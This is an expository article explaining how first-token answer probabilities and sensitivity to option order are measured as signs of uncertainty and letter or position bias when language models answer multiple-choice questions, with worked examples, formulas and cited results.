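# First-Token Probability and Option-Order Sensitivity as Signals of Uncertainty and Position Bias in Language Models

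## Why might answer probabilities and option order reveal how sure a model is?

A language model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because a computer can mark the answers and the scores are easy to compare across models. These questions also provide two easily measured signs of how sure a model is: the probability it gives to an answer letter (A, B, C or D) as the first thing it writes, and how often it picks the same option when the list is rearranged. In *Are You Doubtful?*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2025) used both signs to estimate how hard exam questions are for students, treating a low value of either as a mark of uncertainty. However, many models also favour particular letters or places in the list, whatever the options contain, and this bias affects both signs.

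### From a question to a probability

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text: a whole word, part of a word, or a single character. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually many thousands. Take a question in the layout that most tests use:

```
Question: Which city is the capital of Australia?
A. Sydney
B. Melbourne
C. Canberra
D. Perth
Answer:
```

The text breaks off after the colon, and the model has to continue it. For every token in its vocabulary it calculates a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

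$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. The example below uses invented logits for the four letters. All the other tokens together add 3.4 to the sum, which comes to 33.5.

| Option | Logit | e to the logit | First-token probability | Option probability |
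|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sydney | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| B. Melbourne | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C. Canberra | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| D. Perth | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The first-token probabilities of the letters add up to 0.90, because the model could also have begun with "The" or a line break. Rescaling them to sum to one gives the option probabilities. The letter with the highest probability counts as the answer, here C. The ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Canberra's logit is 1 higher than Sydney's, so Canberra is e times as probable, and it still would be if both logits were ten points higher.

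### Letters in place of whole answers

This way of asking is fairly recent. The older option-text (or "cloze") format gives the model the question without the options, calculates how likely the full text of each option is as a continuation, and picks the most likely one. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) describes four problems with this format. Odd or rare wording lowers the probability of a correct answer. Long answers need a correction for length, and the choice of correction can change which option wins. The model never processes the options side by side, and each option needs at least one separate run.

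The letter format avoids all this with one run and one token, but it also requires the model to match its answer to a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example "What color is corn?", for which a model has to arrive at "yellow" and then map that answer to whichever letter stands beside it. Robinson and his co-authors named this ability symbol binding.

Models differ considerably in how well they answer with letters, and training seems to explain much of the difference. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests, often using human ratings of its responses. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Robinson and colleagues found that the base model GPT-3 scored 57.4% with the best version of the option-text format and 41.4% with letters. InstructGPT, its instruction-tuned descendant, scored 58.4% with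 option text and 77.4% with letters. Codex, a descendant with extra training on computer code, did better with letters on 16 of 20 datasets.

Labelling the options with letters created a new problem, though, because a model's choice could depend on where an answer was listed. Offered pizza, lollipop and French beans in that order, GPT-3 chose A, the pizza. With the list reversed, it chose A again, which was now French beans. A year later, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, showed how far this could shift a test score. They used MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and moved every correct answer to the same letter without changing the questions. The open model llama-30B normally scored 53.1%, but its score rose to 68.2% with all the correct answers at A and fell to 41.2% with all of them at D. OpenAI's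 gpt-3.5-turbo normally scored 67.2%, compared with 74.2% when the correct answers were all at C and 60.9% when they were all at D.

### Confidence or habit

The probability a model gives an answer plausibly reflects its confidence, because training rewards the model for matching its probabilities to what comes next in text. One continuation should get nearly all the probability if the training text clearly supports it; otherwise, the probability should be spread over several. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes this spread as typical of questions whose answers a model does not know.

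The first token also seems to be a good place to measure uncertainty. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly, at each token position in Llama-3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. Entropy peaked at the first token, where it separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer did. Entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. This result carries over to multiple choice only by analogy, because the trivia answers were in words, so the first token already contained part of the answer, while an option letter contains none of it.

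Zotos and colleagues found more direct evidence. On medical licensing questions, Llama 3.1 70B gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.85 when it was right and 0.49 when it was wrong.

But a high probability can also come from a bias toward one letter. A model with no information about Australia might put 0.60 on C simply because it tends to produce C. In the extreme case, a model that put 0.9 on A for every question would look very sure of every answer. Zheng and colleagues gave llama-30B 1,000 questions whose correct answers were split equally among the four letters, and it picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

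An answer that changes when the options are reordered can be read in the same two ways. If a model strongly favours Canberra over Sydney, moving Canberra from C to A should not change its choice. When the margin is small, a slight bias towards one letter can change the answer, and the change then indicates real doubt. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) found that shuffling changes answers mostly where a model is unsure among its top few options. But a model that always answers A will also choose a different option whenever the text at A changes, and this need not reflect any doubt.

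If a model chooses the same answer in every ordering, the choice is harder to attribute to a preference for a particular letter, because the answer appeared under different letters. The answer can still be wrong. For example, a model whose training text often paired Australia with Sydney might choose Sydney as the capital wherever it appeared in the list.

### Doubt, ignorance and chance

People use "uncertainty" to mean at least three things, which the Australian question can distinguish. The split between Canberra and Sydney is doubt about which answer is correct, and both signals are meant to detect this kind of uncertainty.

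Lack of knowledge is different from doubt. It causes epistemic uncertainty, which more information could remove, whereas no information could remove aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of a fair coin toss, where nothing a model could learn would improve on 50% for heads. A perfectly informed model should therefore split its probability evenly between heads and tails, which is maximal doubt with no knowledge missing. A model that has absorbed the common mistake about Sydney and puts 0.95 on it has little doubt, even though it lacks the correct knowledge.

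The definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are not settled. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two: an event is either certain or impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but almost zero if it means how many remain. The two kinds of uncertainty have also been hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two were almost perfectly correlated across a wide range of methods. The probabilities of four answer letters are therefore unlikely to separate them.

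Chance can also affect which answer a model gives, because software has to pick each token from the model's probability distribution. If it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the example gives C every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, C comes up in about 60% of runs and A in about 22%, even though the distribution is the same in every run. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) treats variation between sampled answers as a mixture of sources. Reading the probabilities directly, or comparing option orders under greedy decoding, keeps the randomness of sampling out of the measurement.

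### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the model is right, so 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even when its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Conversely, suppose a model answers ten questions, getting five right with a confidence of 0.99 and five wrong with 0.95. Its average confidence is 97% and its accuracy is 50%, so it is very poorly calibrated, but a cut-off at 0.97 would catch every mistake.

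The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-)$$

where $C^+$ is the confidence of a right answer and $C^-$ that of a wrong one. Say two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.6. Of the four possible pairs, the right answer wins two, loses one and ties one, so the AUC is 2.5 divided by 4, or 0.625. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and that is what the constant 0.6 earns. The overconfident model with five mistakes earns a perfect 1.

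The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare signals on different scales. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for this reason. It also suits the signals here, because a probability varies smoothly while a share of ten orderings changes in steps of a tenth.

Real systems can also have one of these qualities without the other. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a model named Microsoft-Decision-1 reached an AUC of 0.811 on medical questions but was badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.331. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, so the model's probabilities were off by about 33 percentage points on average. Softmax does not prevent this. It makes the probabilities sum to one, but *System One Models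 for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) points out that this does not make them match how often the model is right.

Yona and colleagues found that published AUC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 across many methods and models. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by refusing the less confident answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct ones. With an AUC of 0.85, it still lost about 28%.

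An AUC also becomes harder to calculate as models improve, because it requires wrong answers as well as right ones. The rheumatology study calculated it only where a model had at least five of each, and on one of its exams GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few mistakes to meet that threshold.

### Which models show their probabilities

Reading confidence from the first token requires the answer to come first, which it often no longer does. Chain-of-thought prompts, such as the "Let's think step by step" that Zheng and colleagues used, instruct a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking models are trained to write a long chain of reasoning without being asked. In both cases, the first token may just be the opening word of the reasoning, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) warns that its probability is not the probability of the final answer. Reordering the options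 still works as a test because it needs only the final answer.

Measuring uncertainty this way also requires access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and read every logit. Zotos and colleagues used nine such models because they needed the first-token probabilities to measure uncertainty. Commercial models usually run behind an API, an interface that returns only what the company chooses to provide, and this has varied over time. In their 2023 tests, Zheng and colleagues got no probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo, so they used the first token it wrote instead. By that December, OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explained how to get the logarithm of each output token's probability, along with up to five likely tokens at each position.

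The newest flagship models no longer provide this access to answer probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support log probabilities or allow users to turn off its reasoning. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists log probabilities among the settings that its interface ignores, and states that thinking is on by default for Claude 5 models.

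Option probabilities have meanwhile returned in decision models, also called System One models, which write no text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these models apply softmax to the listed answers alone, in a single run, and names Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, as the first. OpenAI followed in October with a similar service built on GPT-6 Luna. Option order affects these models too. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the options once per question, Jev changed 5.3% of its answers on average across five datasets, and GPT-6 Luna changed 13.2%. In its documentation, TypeSafe AI advises users to reorder the options and check that the answer stays the same.

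## How is confidence read from the first answer token?

With an open-weight model, scoring one question takes a single forward pass, meaning one run of the prompt through the network, and the model doesn't have to write anything. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) scores 41 open-weight models this way. It ends each prompt with "Answer:", takes the next-token logits and applies softmax to the option letters alone. Several small choices can change the result, such as whether the prompt ends in a space.

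### The space before the letter

Most vocabularies contain separate tokens for a letter with and without a space in front of it. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. The natural answer token is " D" if the prompt stops at the colon, and "D" if the prompt already includes the space.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. Stopping at the colon raised every model's accuracy on MMLU, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. Most gains were below three percentage points, but Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion. Calibration often improved too. Expected calibration error fell from 2.6 to 0.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.4 to 1.7 for Gemma 3 4B, but it rose from 3.9 to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

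The other convention, which uses "D" without a space, probably does worse because tokenizers normally attach the space to the letter, so a separate space followed by "D" is an unusual sequence for the model. The argument for it was reasonable, since "D" without a space is exactly the token that labels the option in the list.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a check for this problem. The check tokenizes the prompt alone, then the prompt with an answer attached, and confirms that the second sequence begins with the entire first sequence. A prompt that ends in a space fails if the tokenizer merges that space with the answer letter. When the check fails, the paper's code records a missing value rather than a zero, which could be mistaken for a real measurement.

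### Several tokens for one letter

A model can also express the same choice as "A", " A" or "a". For each option, Zotos and colleagues kept the most probable form. Adding the forms' probabilities is also defensible, because a reply can begin with only one of them. The two rules can give different answers. If a model gives 0.30 to "A", 0.20 to " A", 0.40 to "B" and 0.05 to " B", keeping the most probable form favours B (0.40 to 0.30), but adding the forms favours A (0.50 to 0.45).

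This is a small case of the effect that *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes for whole answers, where "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one idea.

Adding the options' first-token probabilities can count the same token more than once. With one prompt format, *Scoring the Wrong Question* reports a median total of 4.99 for Qwen3-4B, although a probability can't exceed 1. Options shared a first token, and its probability was added once for each of them. Counting each token once gave 0.997. The corrected total still doesn't show which option the model prefers, because the options' first tokens are the same. Moving a shared opening into the prompt and reading the next position measures something different. For Phi-3, this changed the median probability on the options from 0.93 to 0.04.

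### Three scores

Let $p_k$ be the first-token probability of letter $k$ in a question with $K$ options, and let $m$ be the total for all the letters. The option probability is

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{m}, \qquad m = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j$$

Applying softmax to the letters' logits alone gives the same $q_k$. Three common scores follow from it, where $q_{(1)}$ and $q_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest option probabilities:

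$$\text{largest option probability} = q_{(1)}$$

$$\text{top-two gap} = q_{(1)} - q_{(2)}$$

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \ln q_k$$

For $K$ options, the largest option probability ranges from $1/K$ to 1 and the gap from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more confidence. Entropy falls as confidence rises, from $\ln K$ (1.39 for four options) when all options are equally likely to 0 when one option has all the probability. Dividing entropy by $\ln K$ puts questions with different numbers of options on the same scale.

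The scores can rank two questions differently. For example, one question might have option probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16, so the largest probability is the same for both. The gap is much smaller for the first question (0.02 against 0.33), which suggests more doubt about that answer, but entropy is higher for the second (1.24 against 0.79). The gap measures how close the runner-up is, while entropy also depends on how many other options remain plausible. This difference may matter little in practice, because Ok and colleagues found that the gap and entropy did about equally well at identifying answers that change with option order.

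### What rescaling hides

All three scores leave out the probability of tokens other than the option letters. In this invented example, a chat model must choose the planet with the most known moons from A. Jupiter, B. Saturn, C. Uranus and D. Neptune. The first column gives the probabilities when the model starts its reply from scratch, and the second gives them when the reply already begins with "Answer:".

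| First token | Empty reply | Reply begins "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.190 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.570 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.095 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.095 |
| The | 0.70 | 0.010 |
| All other tokens | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| **Total on the letters** | **0.20** | **0.950** |

Rescaling gives 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10 in both cases. The largest option probability is 0.60, the gap is 0.40 and the entropy is 1.09. With an empty reply, however, the model would begin with something other than an option letter 80% of the time. Suppose that 60% of the replies starting with "The" named Jupiter and 40% named Saturn. Jupiter's overall probability would then be at least 0.46 (0.04 + 0.42) and Saturn's at least 0.40 (0.12 + 0.28). Jupiter could well be the more frequent answer, even though Saturn's option probability is three times as high.

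Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a condition under which the missing probability can't change the answer. It has to be smaller than the difference between the two leading options before rescaling:

$$1 - m < p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

With "Answer:" in place, B leads A by 0.38 and the remaining probability is 0.05, so B would stay ahead even if all of that 0.05 belonged to A. With an empty reply, B leads by 0.08 and the remaining probability is 0.80, so A could overtake B. B may still be the model's answer, but the letter probabilities alone can't establish that. Reporting $m$ beside the score lets readers spot such cases.

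The first token can still be misread when the option letters have a high total probability, because "A" is also an English word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", which is scored as answer A because of its first token.

### Templates, examples and temperature

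Prompts for chat models use special tokens to mark the system message, the user's turn and the model's turn. For these models, *Mind the Gap* put an instruction to reply only with "Answer: X" in the system message and the question in the user's turn. It then began the model's turn with "Answer:", a step called prefilling, so that the next token should be a letter. Base models need no such markers, and the same text can end in "Answer:".

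Worked examples in the prompt, known as few-shot examples, also move probability onto the listed answers. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options and added two examples, probability outside the options could have changed at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' predictions on each of three datasets. But for the base models OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, listing the options raised the total probability on them and substantially lowered accuracy.

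These results from *Mind the Gap* for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU show that the layout matters too. The prompts end at the colon, and the calibration error is in percentage points.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9% | 0.5 |
| Five examples added | 65.8% | 0.4 |
| Letters in parentheses | 64.2% | 1.1 |
| Numbers for letters | 62.2% | 1.9 |
| Options before the question | 48.0% | 2.7 |

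Putting the options before the question lowered the model's accuracy by 16 points, but its calibration error stayed low. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than this error, so average confidence must have dropped from about 64% to somewhere between 45% and 51%. The model and the questions were the same, so a confidence score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

Temperature changes the numbers without changing the prompt. It is a setting $T$ that divides every logit before softmax:

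$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures concentrate them on the most likely token, and higher temperatures spread them out. In the example about moons, Saturn's option probability of 0.60 becomes 0.86 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.42 at $T = 2$. The ranking of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but calibration does. Scores from different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

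### Averaging over ten orderings

A score from one ordering still includes any preference for a particular letter. To reduce this effect, Zotos and colleagues ran each question in ten random orderings. Their prompt asked for the letter alone, with no explanation. After each run, they matched the letters' probabilities back to the option texts, and then averaged them for each text:

$$\bar{p}(o) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\big(\ell_m(o)\big)$$

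Here $M$ is the number of orderings, and $\ell_m(o)$ is the letter beside option text $o$ in ordering $m$. If Canberra got 0.60 as C in one ordering and 0.40 as A in another, its average over those two would be 0.50. Finally, they normalised the averages to lie between 0 and 1.

Questions with three options have only six possible orderings, so Zotos and colleagues used all six. Each option's text then appears at each position twice, and a fixed preference for one letter helps every option equally. Ten orderings of four options can't be balanced this way because ten isn't divisible by four, so some of the letter preference can remain in the average.

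The study's main score is the averaged probability of the correct option, which requires the answer key. This score combines confidence with correctness. A model that puts 0.95 on Sydney and 0.03 on the correct answer, Canberra, scores 0.03, which looks like extreme doubt even though the model strongly favours Sydney. The score suits the study's purpose of predicting how many students will answer correctly, because the examiners have the key and a confident mistake may also indicate a hard question.

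Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer has no answer key, so they need the probability of the option the model chose, which is 0.95 here. Zotos and colleagues used this probability to check whether confidence was higher for right answers. The Llama 3.1 70B figures mentioned earlier are averages of it.

### When an API returns few probabilities or none

OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* still includes a `logprobs` setting for requesting token probabilities, but *Using GPT-6* lists it as a setting to remove unless reasoning effort is `none`, which turns off reasoning before the answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept `none`, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not.

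This implies that the first three models can return token probabilities, but OpenAI's guide doesn't say so outright. The documentation for AI SDK, a third-party toolkit, says GPT-6 and later models don't support log probabilities and the toolkit removes the setting from requests. A test request sent directly to OpenAI is the safest way to find out. Older models are at best a temporary alternative because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

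Even an API that returns probabilities may list only the most likely tokens, so some option letters can be missing. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used the top 20 tokens and estimated the probabilities of any missing options from the leftover probability. A missing letter can't be more probable than the last token on the list, so the error is often small. If no letter appeared at all, the paper assigned equal probability to every option. This makes a failed reading look the same as complete uncertainty, so such cases should be counted separately.

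If the API returns no probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. When the model replies immediately with a letter at $T = 1$, each option's share of the answers estimates its probability. This is less precise than reading the probabilities directly. With 100 calls, the estimate for an option whose true probability is 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05.

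Ok and colleagues asked three closed models for one-letter replies to 535 MMLU questions and repeated one option ordering. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer on 16.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 6.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 1.7%. A few calls per question to a model as consistent as GPT-6.1 Sol would nearly always return the same letter and reveal little about its remaining uncertainty. If a model reasons before replying, the letter counts from repeated calls also reflect variation in its reasoning, so they estimate how often it reaches each answer rather than its first-token probability.

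## How is sensitivity to option order measured?

Researchers can measure order sensitivity from a model's final answers alone. They ask the model the same question several times, changing only the order of the options, and record which option text it chooses each time. The result depends on which orderings they test and how they count the changes.

### One question in four orders

Ok and colleagues give an example from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions: "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" The correct answer is heat. They gave the question to Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small open-weight model, in the original order and in three rotations. Each rotation moves the last answer text to the top and the others down one place.

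| Ordering | A | B | C | D | Option probability of A | Option probability of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | heat | light | solar | electrical | not given | not given |
| First rotation | electrical | heat | light | solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Second rotation | solar | electrical | heat | light | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Third rotation | light | solar | electrical | heat | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The model answered A all four times, so it was right in the original order and wrong in the other three. This counts as a flip because the text of its chosen option changed, from heat to electrical, solar and light. To choose the correct answer, heat, every time, the model would have had to answer A, then B, C and D.

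Someone who tested only the original order would have recorded a correct answer and seen no sign of a problem.

### Choosing the orderings

A question with $K$ options has $K!$ possible orderings, which is 24 for four options and 3,628,800 for ten. Studies therefore usually test only some of them. The table compares the main designs for a question with four options.

| Design | Runs | Needs the answer key | Every text equally often at every letter |
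|---|---|---|---|
| All orderings | 24 | No | Yes |
| Cyclic orderings | 4 | No | Yes |
| An ordering and its reversal | 2 | No | No |
| Ten random orderings | 10 | No | No |
| Correct answer moved to each letter in turn | 4 | Yes | Guaranteed only for the correct text |

Testing every ordering is practical when a question has few options. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2024) tested all six orderings of the three options in each of 451 biopsychology questions.

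Cyclic orderings are the rotations in the radiator example. Zheng and colleagues used them to reduce the number of runs from $K!$ to $K$. These orderings are balanced, meaning that each option's text appears equally often at every letter, but they mostly keep the same options next to each other. In the radiator question, "electrical" comes straight after "solar" in every ordering except the one that puts "electrical" first. Rotations can therefore miss changes that depend on which options are adjacent.

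Ok and colleagues ran eight models on four-option questions under all 24 orderings to measure how much the rotations miss. On average, 37.7% of questions flipped across the four rotations and 47.2% across all 24 orderings. The two designs ranked the combinations of model and benchmark almost identically (rank correlation 0.997), so rotations are good enough for comparing models. They give weaker evidence about a single question, because about 10.5% of the questions that were stable under the rotations flipped under a different balanced set of four orderings.

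The design that requires the least compute compares one ordering of the options with its reversal, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) did in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. It can miss position bias when the number of options is odd, because the middle option stays in place. A model that answered C to every five-option question would choose the same text both times and appear perfectly consistent.

Reversing the option texts while keeping the letters fixed changes both the letter and the position of nearly every option. To separate the two effects, Wei and colleagues also tested two other reversals. In one, they reversed only the letters and left the texts in place. In the other, they reversed the order of the options but kept each text with its letter. On MMLU, Google's PaLM 2 changed 15.9% of its answers when only the letters changed, 25.6% when only the positions changed and 32.1% when both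 did. Because these rates differ, a study has to state exactly what it reversed.

Random orderings, such as the ten that Zotos and colleagues used in *Are You Doubtful?*, change each option's neighbours as well as its position, but one option may appear at A four times and at D only once. This imbalance matters little for counting flips but more for statistics that count letters. Ok and colleagues found an average flip rate of 35.7% with sets of four random orderings, close to the 37.7% from rotations.

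### Counting changed answers

The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen text changes at least once across the tested orderings. If $z_q(\pi)$ is the text a model chooses for question $q$ under ordering $\pi$, then for $N$ questions

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{q : z_q(\pi) \text{ is not the same for every tested } \pi\}$$

Adding orderings can raise the flip rate but never lower it, so rates measured with four orderings and with ten are not directly comparable. Each question whose answer changes counts once, so the radiator question, with four different answers, counts as much as one where a single ordering changed the answer.

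Accuracy also limits the flip rate. Every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer, since at most one of the chosen texts is correct. If $A$ is the average accuracy over $K$ cyclic orderings, then

$$F \le \min\big(1,\; K(1-A)\big)$$

A model that is right 95% of the time can flip on at most 20% of four-option questions, or 10% of two-option questions. Because accuracy limits the flip rate in this way, part of the difference between strong and weak models' flip rates comes from their difference in accuracy.

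The fluctuation rate of Wei and colleagues is the share of questions with different answers under an ordering and its reversal:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[z_q(\pi) \neq z_q(\pi^{\mathrm{rev}})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With two options, a fluctuation rate of 100% means the model chose the same letter in both orders on every question. Wei and colleagues found this rate for the 7B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2 on Winogrande, a set of two-option questions about what a blank in a sentence refers to.

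Position consistency is the share of answers that stay the same when two options swap positions. With two options, it equals one minus the flip rate. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, measured it on Italian questions with one correct and one incorrect option. They also reported accuracy with the correct option first and second, and these results show why consistency must be measured separately from accuracy.

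Without a supporting passage, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 69.5% with the correct option first and 66.2% with it second. A model that picks the first option in both orders is right only when the correct option comes first, and the reverse holds for a model that picks the second option in both orders. The 3.3-point difference in accuracy is therefore only how much more often Gemma picked the first option both times than the second option both times. The same two accuracies are compatible with a flip rate anywhere from 3.3% to 64.3%.

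Replies that name no option make order sensitivity harder to measure. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 7,609 questions in each order and gave 507 of these invalid replies when the correct option came first and 2,026 when it came second. Dropping the invalid replies would leave a different set of questions for each order, while counting them as wrong would mix formatting failures with changed answers. Ok and colleagues kept a question only if the model gave a usable answer under every ordering.

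Choice-order probability describes a single question, and it uses more of the answers than a yes-or-no flip does. It is the share of $M$ tested orderings in which the model selects a given text $o$:

$$c_q(o) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[z_q(\pi_m) = o\big]$$

If a model picks Canberra in seven of ten orderings and Sydney in three, Canberra's choice-order probability is 0.7 and Sydney's is 0.3. Zotos and colleagues recorded this probability for the correct option, which requires the answer key. Without a key, the choice-order probability of the most frequently chosen answer text measures how consistent the model was.

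Ten orderings give only a rough estimate. Suppose a model picks Canberra in half of all 24 orderings. If ten orderings were drawn at random without repeats, the share in which it picks Canberra would have a standard error of about 0.12, so results of 0.4 and 0.6 would both be common.

Choice-order probability also loses information about near misses. In the radiator question, the model favoured heat, which had an average probability of 0.40 over the three rotations, compared with about 0.23 for light and about 0.19 for each of the other two texts. But its preference for A was strong enough to override this, so every text has a choice-order probability of 0.25, as if the model had no idea which was correct.

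### Accuracy by letter

These counts don't show which letters a model favours. The simplest way to find out is to count how often it picks each letter, but this can be misleading if the answer key is uneven. If C were correct for 40% of the questions, a perfect model would choose C 40% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using recalls. The recall of C is the share of questions with the correct answer at C that the model gets right, so a perfect model has a recall of 100% for every letter whatever the key looks like. Their statistic, RStd, is the standard deviation of the recalls:

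$$\mathrm{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(R_j - \bar{R}\big)^2}$$

Here $R_j$ is the recall of letter $j$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average recall. A model that always answered A would have recalls of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, giving an RStd of 43.3 points.

In a benchmark's original order, the recall for each answer letter is calculated from different questions, so chance and question difficulty also affect it. An unbiased model that is 67% accurate on 250 questions per letter would typically have an RStd of about 2.6 points by chance alone.

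Moving every question's correct answer to A, then to B, and so on removes this problem, because accuracy for each letter is then measured on the same questions. The accuracy range is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across these placements. The table gives Zheng and colleagues' MMLU accuracies for four models, with the standard deviation and range calculated from them.

| Model | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D | Standard deviation | Accuracy range |
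|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 9.7 points | 27.0 points |
| falcon-inst-40B | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 12.8 points | 30.8 points |
| llama-2-70B | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 2.8 points | 7.1 points |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 4.8 points | 13.3 points |

For gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues reported an RStd of 5.5 points using the original option order, fairly close to the 4.8 calculated here. The range is easier to interpret than RStd because it is the largest change in score that putting every correct answer at the same letter could cause. But it depends on only two of the letters, and both statistics can be zero for a model that often changes its answer when the options are reordered but has no overall preference for any letter.

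### The best and worst order for each question

Measured sensitivity is much larger when researchers choose the ordering separately for each question. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) used the answer key to find an ordering that made the model right, where one existed, and an ordering that made it wrong. The sensitivity gap is the difference between the best and worst accuracies.

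GPT-4 normally scored 57.0% on MMLU's abstract algebra questions. Its accuracy fell by 30 points with the worst orderings and rose by 23 with the best. The published version of the study, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), added Llama 2 13B, which had the largest gap.

| Model | Usual accuracy | Worst orderings | Best orderings | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57% | 27% | 80% | 53 points |
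| InstructGPT | 33% | 2% | 72% | 70 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 0% | 85% | 85 points |

GPT-4's gap means that on 53% of the questions, some orderings led to a correct answer and others to a wrong one. Randomly shuffling the options would typically move the score by less than 53 points, because it makes some answers right and others wrong, and these changes largely cancel out across a test. To reach 27% or 80%, someone would have to use the answer key to choose an ordering for each question separately.

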